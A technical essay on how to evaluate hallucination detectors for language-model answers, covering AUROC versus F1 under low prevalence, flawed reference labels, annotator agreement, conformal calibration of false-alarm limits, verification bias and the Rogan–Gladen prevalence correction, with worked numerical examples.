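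AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but most of that range is useless to an operator. If 4.5% of claims are false, most flags are wrong at any false-alarm rate above 4.7% (0.045 / 0.955), even if the detector catches every error. That is about 95% of the range.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no false answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. This happens if 1% of correct answers score higher than every false answer and the other 99% score lower. A judge with old training data could come close to this result if it confidently rejected true claims about recent events.

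### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detector A gives high scores to 60% of false claims and 1% of correct ones, and scores the rest at random. Detector B gives its lowest scores to 59% of correct claims, but cannot tell the other 41% from false ones. The chance that a random false claim outscores a random correct one is the same for both, counting a random ordering as half a win:

A: 0.60 × (0.99 + 0.01/2) + 0.40 × (0.99/2) = 0.795

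B: 0.59 + 0.41/2 = 0.795

The table shows what each does with 10,000 claims, 450 of them false.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 270 (60%) | 96 | 74% |
| B | 1% | 11 (2.4%) | 96 | 10% |
| A | 41% | 343 (76%) | 3,916 | 8% |
| B | 41% | 450 (100%) | 3,916 | 10% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, detector A is useful and detector B is nearly useless. At four minutes per flag, reviewers could check A's 366 flags in about 24 hours. B is better only for an operator who must catch every error and has about 290 hours to check 4,366 flags.

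B's AUROC also depends on how many easy correct claims the test contains. If the test left out the 59% that B recognizes as correct, B's AUROC would be 0.5, even though the detector would be the same.

### Why F1 changes with prevalence

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it changes with prevalence as precision does. In the notation of the precision formula,

F1 = 2pT / (pT + p + (1 − p)F)

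The next table applies this to the detector from the earlier examples, which catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct claims. The last column gives the F1 score for flagging every claim.

| Prevalence | F1 of the detector | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 4.5% | 41% | 9% |
| 12.7% | 64% | 23% |
| 50% | 84% | 67% |

Flagging every claim in a test set where half are false gives a higher F1 than this detector achieves when 4.5% of claims are false. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between datasets with different proportions of false claims.

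In *HalluScan*, the differences in F1 between datasets mostly reflect how many answers were false. The paper tested four small models on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Their answers were false 2.5% of the time on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (real Google queries) and 93% on TruthfulQA. For each of six detection methods, the paper then chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and tried it on the others. Thresholds chosen on Natural Questions had an average F1 of 0.82 there, 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.85, 0.96 and 0.05 on the same three datasets, in that order.

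### Labels that count long answers as false

Researchers need reference labels to calculate any of these scores, and many have labelled answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much this affects a detector's apparent performance. The word-overlap measure they studied, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. If the series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

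2L / (m + n)

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its word overlap with a reference answer scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "330 metres". The correct answer "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall to the tip, including antennas" has 12 words and scores 4/14, or 0.29, so the rule labels it a hallucination. The wrong answer "324 metres" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5, so the rule labels it correct. A detector that wrongly flagged the first answer and wrongly passed the second would be graded as correct on both.

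Janiak and colleagues had two models answer questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They scored six detectors against word-overlap labels and then against labels from a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets for each set of labels.

| Detector | What it measures | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens are | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
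| Length-normalized entropy | Uncertainty per token over several answers | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between answers | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | Differences in internal states between answers | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | Number of independent directions in the internal states | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | Spread of the internal states in one answer | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |

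Replacing word-overlap labels with the judge's labels lowered nine of the 12 averages and changed the ranking. For Llama, eRank fell from first to fourth. The largest single drop was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. Since 0.5 is chance, the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score, but as a share of the original score it is 31.5%.

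Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, including cases where the two methods disagreed, to find out which labels were better. In their view, 60% of the answers that word overlap had labelled false were correct, compared with 26% of those the judge had labelled false. Both shares are probably higher than in an ordinary sample because of how the researchers chose the answers. Even so, the judge's labels are clearly better, though not reliable enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%.

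Answer length explains much of the inflation in detector scores. Word overlap penalizes long answers, and some detectors give long answers high scores. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In one test, repeating the content of Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts stayed the same.

Answer length also predicts errors when the judge supplies the labels. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.713, better than four of the five detectors in that comparison. But this depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for concise answers, incorrect ones were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When they asked for long answers, the average lengths were almost identical. A detector that relies on length could therefore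 do well on short quiz answers but flag correct answers elsewhere just because they are thorough.

### When "I don't know" counts as an error

Studies also differ in how they label refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, while *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out. Counting them can make a poor detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector can't distinguish false answers from correct ones but gives every refusal the highest score. If refusals make up a third of the items labelled as hallucinations, its AUROC is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.67. Leaving out the refusals lowers it to 0.5.

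Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found evidence of this problem in seven detectors that use uncertainty. They asked two models each question in many ways, sometimes adding that the model could say "I don't know". The detectors saw only the original question. When a model never answered a question correctly but admitted uncertainty at least once, the detectors' average score was 0.57. When it always answered wrongly without admitting uncertainty, the average was 0.42, and the detectors missed half of these errors. Scores varied widely between detectors. The first group may also include confident wrong answers to the original question, so the comparison doesn't isolate refusals.

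### Datasets that give away the answer

Some test sets contain false answers that a language model wrote on request. For HaluEval, researchers told ChatGPT to write answers that sounded plausible but were wrong. A detector may learn to recognize the style of these answers instead of checking whether an answer is true.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how well wording alone separates false answers from reference answers, using a simple baseline that ignores the model's internal states. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. In all four sets, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. A detector that scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore be using only the wording.

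They also tested their own probe, based on how a model's internal states change from layer to layer. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions.

Removing the answers from the prompt may not remove every clue. The paper reports that its baseline is at chance on two datasets of freely written answers, but its results table gives 0.77 for one of them, HaluBench. The best probes reached 0.91 there, so wording may explain part of their success. On the other dataset, RAGTruth, the text puts all methods between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. These conflicts make the paper's results on freely written answers less certain than its finding about HaluEval.

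A probe can also do worse than chance on a new dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on HaluBench when they trained it on other HaluBench answers, but 0.31 when they trained it on RAGTruth. At 0.31, correct answers usually score higher than false ones, so the probe mainly flags correct answers.

### How the test set-up changes the score

Li and colleagues say that scores from earlier studies are hard to compare because the studies used different models, prompts and settings to generate answers. They therefore tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one set-up, but the ranking of detectors still depended on the model. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity scored 0.76 and asking the model to assess its own answer scored 0.72. With Qwen3 8B, perplexity scored 0.67 and self-assessment scored 0.77.

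Semantic entropy shows how far scores for one method can vary between studies.

| Study | Models | Answers sampled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral | 10 | 0.790 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.760 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 10 | 0.712 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.625 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.590 |
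| *HalluScan* | Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | 5 | 0.527 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.760 in one study and 0.625 in another on the same Llama model. The studies sampled different numbers of answers, but they also used different questions and treated refusals differently, so the number of samples may not explain the gap. An operator who read only one of these papers could judge semantic entropy very differently from one who read only the other.

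*HalluScan* reports a higher score for semantic entropy than the method would have received as designed. Semantic entropy and two other methods gave correct answers slightly higher scores than false ones, so the author reversed their scores after seeing the results. On ARC-Challenge, this raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70. Only five of the 200 answers on that dataset were false, so both figures are very uncertain.

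The six methods in *HalluScan* averaged an AUROC of 0.545 on Natural Questions, their lowest average across the three datasets. These questions come from real users, so the result is discouraging for open-domain detection, but the study used much smaller models than current chatbots do.

### What happens in real conversations?

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* avoids artificial errors by using 800 answers from real conversations recorded in 2023. People labelled 251 of them, or 31.4%, as hallucinations. Six language models judged each answer without looking anything up. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates. The last column assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same if only 4.5% of answers were hallucinations.

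| Detector | F1 | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate | Precision if 4.5% were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 63.9% | 64.5% | 63.3% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 72.1% | 53.9% | 28% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% | 49.8% | 53.9% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 49.0% | 54.4% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 45.8% | 56.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 27.9% | 62.0% | 8% | 14% |

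Qwen3 and Gemma are only two points apart on F1, but Qwen3 flagged 94 of the 549 correct answers and Gemma flagged 155. Mistral has by far the lowest F1, below the 48% that flagging every answer would score, so an operator who chose by F1 would rule it out. Yet it has the lowest false-alarm rate, and its flags were almost as precise as Qwen3's.

Qwen3 did slightly better when it was also given the previous exchange in the conversation. Its F1 rose to 64.3%, and its false-alarm rate fell to about 13%.

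Qwen3's original rates would give a precision of 79% instead of 63% on a constructed set in which half the answers were false. Constructed errors may also be easier to detect, which would widen the gap. The gap was much wider in Lin and colleagues' test on peer reviews, at 87% versus 7.4%.

An F1 of 63.9% should be judged against how well people agreed about these answers. Even pairs of annotators, compared in the same way, averaged only 73.8%, so some of Qwen3's apparent false alarms may reflect debatable labels. In addition, only 157 of the 251 labelled hallucinations conflicted with facts, while most of the rest conflicted with what the user had asked. If an operator wants to flag only false statements, some of the flags that this study counts as correct would be false alarms.

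### When is AUROC the right measure?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu defend AUROC for comparing detectors across datasets because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the share of false answers. A researcher developing a detector often doesn't know how often a future service will give false answers, or how harmful a missed error will be compared with a false alarm. F1 and precision depend on the threshold and the share of false answers in the test, and both may be different in that service.

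This defence is strongest when researchers test several detectors on the same answers with the same reliable labels. If one detector's ROC curve is above another's at every false-alarm rate, its AUROC is higher and it is the better choice, however common false answers are and however harmful each kind of error is. If the curves cross, as those of detectors A and B do, the better choice depends on which false-alarm rate the operator can accept. The defence also holds only if nothing but the share of false answers changes. If the new questions are harder, AUROC can change too.

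AUROC also makes better use of a small test set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluBench sample contains 250 correct answers, so a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to two or three of them. A detection rate measured at that false-alarm rate would be very unreliable, whereas AUROC uses every pair of a correct and a false answer.

A low AUROC can also rule out a detector. Suppose that a higher score never means that an answer is less likely to be false. The ROC curve then cannot bend upwards, which limits the detection rate at any false-alarm rate F:

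T ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1 + F

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.545 can catch at most 10% of errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.795 can catch at most 60%. Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.795, but at that false-alarm rate A catches 60% of errors and B catches 2.4%.

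## How should such a detector be evaluated?

An operator has to test a detector on the service where it will run, because published scores come from other questions and models and often rely on doubtful labels. The test should show how many false answers the detector catches, how many correct answers it flags, and how certain both figures are.

### Questions, dates and labels

The evaluator starts with a random sample of real questions from the service's logs, with personal details removed. Choosing hard questions, or only those that users complained about, would raise the share of false answers and make precision look too good. If a topic matters more than its share of traffic suggests, the evaluator can sample it more heavily and weight the answers to correct for this. For example, if medical questions make up 5% of traffic but 25% of the sample, each medical answer gets a weight of 0.2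 (5/25) and every other answer gets 1.27 (95/75).

Each claim also needs a date on which it has to be correct. The simplest choice is the day the model gave the answer. The evaluator should run the detector close to that date and save the pages it retrieves, because a later search may return facts that changed after that date.

Two people then label every claim independently, using four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
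|---|---|---|
| True | Evidence supports the claim on the date of truth | "The tower is 330 metres tall to the tip." |
| False | Evidence contradicts the claim on that date | "The tower is 324 metres tall to the tip." |
| Undetermined | A thorough search does not settle it | "A cyclist took the first photograph of the new antenna." |
| Not factual | It is an opinion, advice or a greeting | "The tower looks best at dusk." |

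The rates exclude claims labelled "not factual". The evaluator should report the number of undetermined claims and calculate each rate twice, once counting the undetermined claims as true and once counting them as false.

Annotators must not see the detector's flags. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the automatic judge's verdict, which tends to bias people's labels towards that verdict. If an annotator agrees with a wrong flag, the false alarm is counted as a correct detection.

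### How much do annotators agree?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, measured annotator agreement on answers without a supplied source. Forty people corrected 150 Chinese answers, four per answer. Half the people used Google and half used GPT-4o with search. The researchers counted deleted text as false and found that pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 79.6% of tokens. They also compared rewriting with an earlier project in which people only highlighted errors, and reported agreement of 75.6% for rewriting and 46.2% for highlighting.

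Agreement did not differ significantly between the 59 open-ended questions and the 91 that called for a short list of names or numbers. The annotators' background mattered more. Those from outside computer science, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 25% more text than computer scientists, perhaps because many questions were about history or art. An operator should therefore match annotators to topics where possible. The earlier project had selected answers that appeared to contain errors, so agreement on ordinary traffic may differ.

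When false claims are rare, a high percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 claims as false, but only 15 of these are the same claims. They agree on 93% of all claims, mostly because both leave most claims unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 claims as false, but only 15 of those claims are the same. They agree on 93% of all claims, but chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.26. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives a real example with three language models as annotators. In one category they agreed on a high percentage of answers because they marked nearly all of them "false", but κ was low. An evaluation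 should report both κ and the agreement on false claims alone, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%, in the first example.

Mistaken labels also limit how small a false-alarm rate an evaluation can measure. In a set of 10,000 claims, 450 of them false, a perfect detector would flag exactly those 450. If annotators had labeled 20% of the false claims as true, 90 of the correct flags would count as false alarms. The detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and a precision of 80%.

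A third person should settle disagreements between the two annotators and recheck a random sample of the claims on which they agreed. Rechecking only the claims where the detector and the label disagree would favour the detector, because nobody would find the cases where both were wrong. For example, an audit of the labels in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that looks for invented references, reclassified 27 papers as real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus had flagged eight. Under the old labels, all these false alarms would have counted as detected errors.

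Annotators need good search tools as well. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), automatic annotators with a fact-checking tool matched the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But if people label claims with the same tool that the detector uses, they may repeat the tool's mistakes and miss the detector's false alarms.

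### A matched experiment

A matched experiment measures the cost of the open domain by running one judge on the same claims under four conditions.

| Condition | What the judge receives with the claim |
|---|---|
| Source supplied | A text that settles the claim |
| Small evidence store | Results of a search through a few hundred such texts |
| Open search | Results of a search of the live web |
| No evidence | Nothing else |

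The increase in errors when the detector has to search a small store, rather than being given the source, measures the effect of having to find the right text. The further increase with open search measures the effect of a much larger collection, including outdated and conflicting pages. The two increases add up to the total effect of working in the open domain. Comparing these results with the condition without evidence shows whether searching helps at all.

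The judge, its instructions and the rule for raising a flag must stay the same across conditions. If the detector produces scores, the evaluator can instead set each condition's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, then compare detection rates. The supplied source should be an ordinary page that is correct as of the date used to judge the answers, not a note written with the verdict in mind.

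Using the same claims makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that the judge wrongly flags 60 of 2,000 correct claims with the source supplied and 140 with open search, including 40 that it flags both times. The false-alarm rates are 3% and 7%. Only the claims whose result changed affect the difference: open search added 100 false alarms and removed 20. With n correct claims, b added alarms and c removed ones, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are

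(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 4 percentage points, with an interval from 2.9 to 5.1. Two separate samples of 2,000 claims would give a wider interval, from about 2.7 to 5.3.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Pavlíček and colleagues compared small stores with full collections, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) ran a judge on the same answers with and without web search. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied four detectors to the same claims. On formation energies, a chemical property, disagreement between repeated answers revealed 67% of the errors, while comparison with reference data revealed 31%. The reference data worked better where the software could extract claims reliably.

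The matched experiment can include only claims that some text confirms or refutes. It doesn't measure how often a detector flags true claims that nobody has written down, so the evaluator has to separately count flags on claims that no text confirms or refutes.

### Conformal p-values

The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers, the calibration set, and measure performance on another, because a threshold that looks best on one set partly fits chance features of that set. All claims from the same answer should go in the same set, as should answers to nearly identical questions.

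A conformal p-value compares a new answer's score with the scores of n calibration answers known to be correct:

q = (1 + number of correct calibration answers that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

Suppose there are 999 correct calibration answers and 19 of them score at least as high as the new answer. Then q is 20/1,000, or 2%. The detector flags the answer if the operator's limit on the false-alarm rate, α, is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

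This works because a new correct answer from the same source is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the calibration answers, so its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%. The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the answers doesn't affect how likely the data are. The limit holds even if the score is useless as a measure of truth, but such a score catches few errors.

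Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several scores, including semantic entropy. If a detector flagged an answer whenever any one of four independent p-values was at most 10%, it would wrongly flag 34% of correct answers (1 − 0.9⁴). Their method therefore sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and raises a flag if, for some position j,

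the j-th smallest p-value ≤ (α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))) × (j / K)

The small constant ε allows for chance variation in the calibration set. With four scores, α at 10% and ε close to zero, the cut-offs are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Two p-values of 2% are enough for a flag, but one by itself is not. The scores may depend on one another, as measures of disagreement between the same answers usually do.

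If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below α with a chosen high probability. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 1,000 calibration questions they usually used were too few for this strong guarantee, and they chose the cut-offs empirically to give a 10% false-alarm rate. Their results show how the combined score performs at that rate, but they don't show that the guarantee holds in practice.

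At 10%, the method caught 82% to 91% of what the researchers counted as hallucinations on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. They counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough words with the reference answer. If 15 of the 20 were correct, the question still counted as a hallucination, so a flag on one of those correct answers would not count as a false alarm. Calibrating on single answers labeled by humans would avoid this problem.

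### The CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) introduces the CRC Monitor, which checks an answer while the model is still writing it. A second model scores the safety of the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a single threshold, which is set with conformal risk control (CRC).

Suppose that a candidate threshold causes k false alarms among n correct calibration answers. The monitor uses the most sensitive threshold for which

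(n / (n + 1)) × (k / n) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the limit on the false-alarm rate. The left side simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1), which amounts to adding one imaginary correct answer that always triggers an alarm. For a 1% limit, n must be at least 99, since otherwise even a threshold with no false alarms fails the test.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over many calibration sets, but the true rate may be higher with any particular set. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%. The table shows how many false alarms each rule allows among 300 correct calibration answers, using an exact binomial bound for the stricter rule.

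| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Allowed by the average rule | Allowed by the stricter rule (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 14 | 8 |
| 10% | 29 | 21 |

The monitor counts a correct answer as a false alarm if any step triggers an alarm, so the limit applies to whole answers. A detector that scores single claims can do the same by calibrating on the highest claim score in each answer. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess how closely mistakes on different claims are related.

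Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, not on open-domain questions. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, but its detection rate depended on which score it used. At a false-alarm rate of about 30% on Mistral 7B's mathematical solutions, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong ones when a model trained to check reasoning supplied the score, and about half when the score was the lowest token probability in each step.

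### What a false-alarm limit does not guarantee

The guarantees for conformal p-values and the CRC Monitor hold only if future correct answers resemble the calibration answers. A new model, a new mix of topics or a change in the search engine can break this condition. Even when it holds, the limit applies only to the average false alarm rate across all correct answers. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct answers on old topics and 32% on recent events, and recent events make up a tenth of the correct answers, the overall rate is 5%. An operator who needs a limit for recent events has to calibrate on them separately.

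A limit on the false-alarm rate also doesn't determine precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because precision depends on the detection rate and the prevalence of errors too. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% of the problems wrong and Mistral 7B got 74% wrong. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, the monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's errors and 80% of Mistral's when the false-alarm rate was limited to 20%. If it flagged exactly 20% of the correct solutions from each model, 92% of its alarms would be correct for Mistral and 29% for Haiku.

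Badshah and colleagues instead limit the share of wrong verdicts among those a judge is confident enough to give. Their judge first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if it is unsure, and leaves the answer to a person if it is still unsure. This limit doesn't determine the precision of the flags either. In a service where 4.5% of answers are false, a judge that confidently passed every answer would meet a 5% limit without catching any errors.

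An operator can calculate a confidence bound for precision by checking a random sample of flags. The bound applies only while the prevalence of false answers stays close to what it was when the flags were sampled, so the operator needs to check a new sample when the model changes.

### No false alarms in 300 correct answers

If a detector raises no false alarm on 300 correct answers, its false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%, but it need not be zero. With a true rate of F, the chance of no false alarm in n independent correct answers is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

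F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 answers the bound is 1.0%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. One false alarm in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

*FinVerBench* (2026) tested 14 runs of language models on 43 financial statements that contained no errors. Only Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of them, while nine runs flagged at least 95%. Zero false alarms on 43 statements is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.7%. At that rate, if 4.5% of items were false and the model caught 80% of them, only 36% of its flags would be right.

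The rule requires independent answers that weren't used to choose the threshold. Three hundred claims from 40 answers don't qualify, because mistakes within an answer are often related. The evaluator can calculate an interval for such data with a cluster bootstrap, which involves drawing whole answers at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with 82 papers, keeping all the comparisons from one paper together. The bootstrap cannot replace the bound when there are no false alarms, because every new sample would also have none.

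### Why people must check unflagged answers

Reviewers normally see only flagged answers, so they don't find the errors the detector missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above a limit such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about cancer in men with lower levels.

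Verification bias is common and easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Suppose a detector flags 1,350 of 10,000 answers and reviewers confirm that 400 of these are false. They also check 500 random unflagged answers and find that six are false.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |
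| Answers checked | 1,350 | 500 | 1,850 |
| False answers found | 400 | 6 | 406 |
| Estimated false answers | 400 | 104 | 504 |
| Estimated correct answers | 950 | 8,546 | 9,496 |

The six errors are 1.2% of the sample, which corresponds to about 104 of all 8,650 unflagged answers. The detection rate is therefore

400 / (400 + 8,650 × 6/500) ≈ 79%

Using only the 1,850 checked answers, without weights, would give a detection rate of 99% (400/406) and a false-alarm rate of 66% (950/1,444). The correct false-alarm rate is 10% (950/9,496). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking mainly positive results makes a test seem to miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than it does. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes's correction, which uses the results for checked cases to estimate the numbers among unchecked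 ones. Here each sampled unflagged answer represents 17.3 answers.

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged answers runs from 0.44% to 2.6%, or between 38 and 224 missed errors, so the detection rate could be from about 64% to 91%. Changing one of the 500 labels would move the estimate to 77% or 82%. The title of the PSA paper calls statistical corrections inadequate "when there are few false negatives".

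If the evaluator checked 2,000 unflagged answers instead of 500 and found 24 errors, the interval would narrow to about 72% to 86%. At four minutes an answer, this would take 133 hours instead of 33. The evaluator may do better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed errors are probably more common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Rare errors can be hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set targets of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each test, and 100 confirmed problems in total. The target for confirmed problems proved difficult to reach, and the intervals for the detection rate stayed wide.

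### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the evaluator knows the detection rate T and the false-alarm rate F, the flag rate alone gives an estimate of how many later answers are false. The flag rate r equals pT + (1 − p)F. Solving for the prevalence p gives

p = (r − F) / (T − F)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). If T is 80%, F is 10% and the flag rate is 13.5%, the estimated prevalence is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%.

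The correction can remain unbiased when the prevalence of correct answers differs between the calibration and test sets. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated calibration sets in which between 25% and 75% of answers were correct and applied the results to a test set where half were. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while the alternatives they compared did not. The simulation held the judge's error rates constant.

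Small changes in F cause large errors in the prevalence estimate. If F drifts unnoticed from 10% to 11.5%, the formula gives a prevalence of 7% when it is still 5%. At these values, each percentage point of drift in F shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points, while a ten-point fall in T shifts it by only 0.7 points. The evaluator should therefore relabel a sample of correct answers regularly, and always after a change to the model or the detector.

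The correction can also fail when a detector is applied to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured T − F, known as Youden's J, for judges marking answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Because the formula divides by J, a small value magnifies every error. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before relying on the correction.

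Other failures are easier to notice:

- If the flag rate is below the assumed F, the estimated prevalence is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, this happened to three of four estimates for one catalogue of films, where a crucial error rate rested on only three labels.
- If the detector raises no flags, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case.
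- T and F must refer to the same unit as the flag rate. Rates for single claims cannot correct the share of whole answers flagged.

Even when the error rates are stable, the estimate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in T and F. Suppose an evaluator labels 2,100 random answers, finds that 100 are false, and estimates from the full set that T is 80% and F is 10%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of about ±2.1 percentage points for a corrected estimate of 5% on 10,000 new answers. The labels alone estimate the original prevalence to within ±0.9 points.

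Lee and colleagues found a similar result for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, human evaluation alone would have given a less variable estimate than any of the judges. The correction is therefore most useful between audits, when there are new flags but no new labels. Even then, it may establish little. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points for the corrected difference between two experimental conditions.

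### What to report

The share of errors a detector catches at a fixed low false-alarm rate is more useful to an operator than AUROC. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B, a word-overlap score on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.87 but caught only 30% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. Semantic entropy on CoQA had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.85, but caught 57% at the same false-alarm rate. *HALLMARK* likewise compares detectors by their detection and false-alarm rates, and uses F1 only within a single dataset.

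The next table reports the worked example at two thresholds. The second column assumes that a stricter threshold, chosen on separate data, flags 275 of the 10,000 answers and that 180 of those 275 are false. The reviewers have already checked all 275, so raising the threshold requires no new labels, though lowering it would.

| Measure (95% interval) | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
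| False-alarm rate | 10.0% (9.4–10.6%) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) |
| Detection rate | 79% (64–91%) | 36% (29–41%) |
| Precision at natural prevalence | 30% (27–32%) | 65% (60–71%) |
| Reviewer hours per confirmed error | 0.23 (0.21–0.25) | 0.10 (0.09–0.11) |

The intervals for detection include only the uncertainty from sampling unflagged answers. The other intervals are calculated as if the 10,000 answers were a random sample of the service's traffic. Reviewer hours are calculated at four minutes per flag. They exclude time spent on unflagged answers, and the evaluator should list that time separately.

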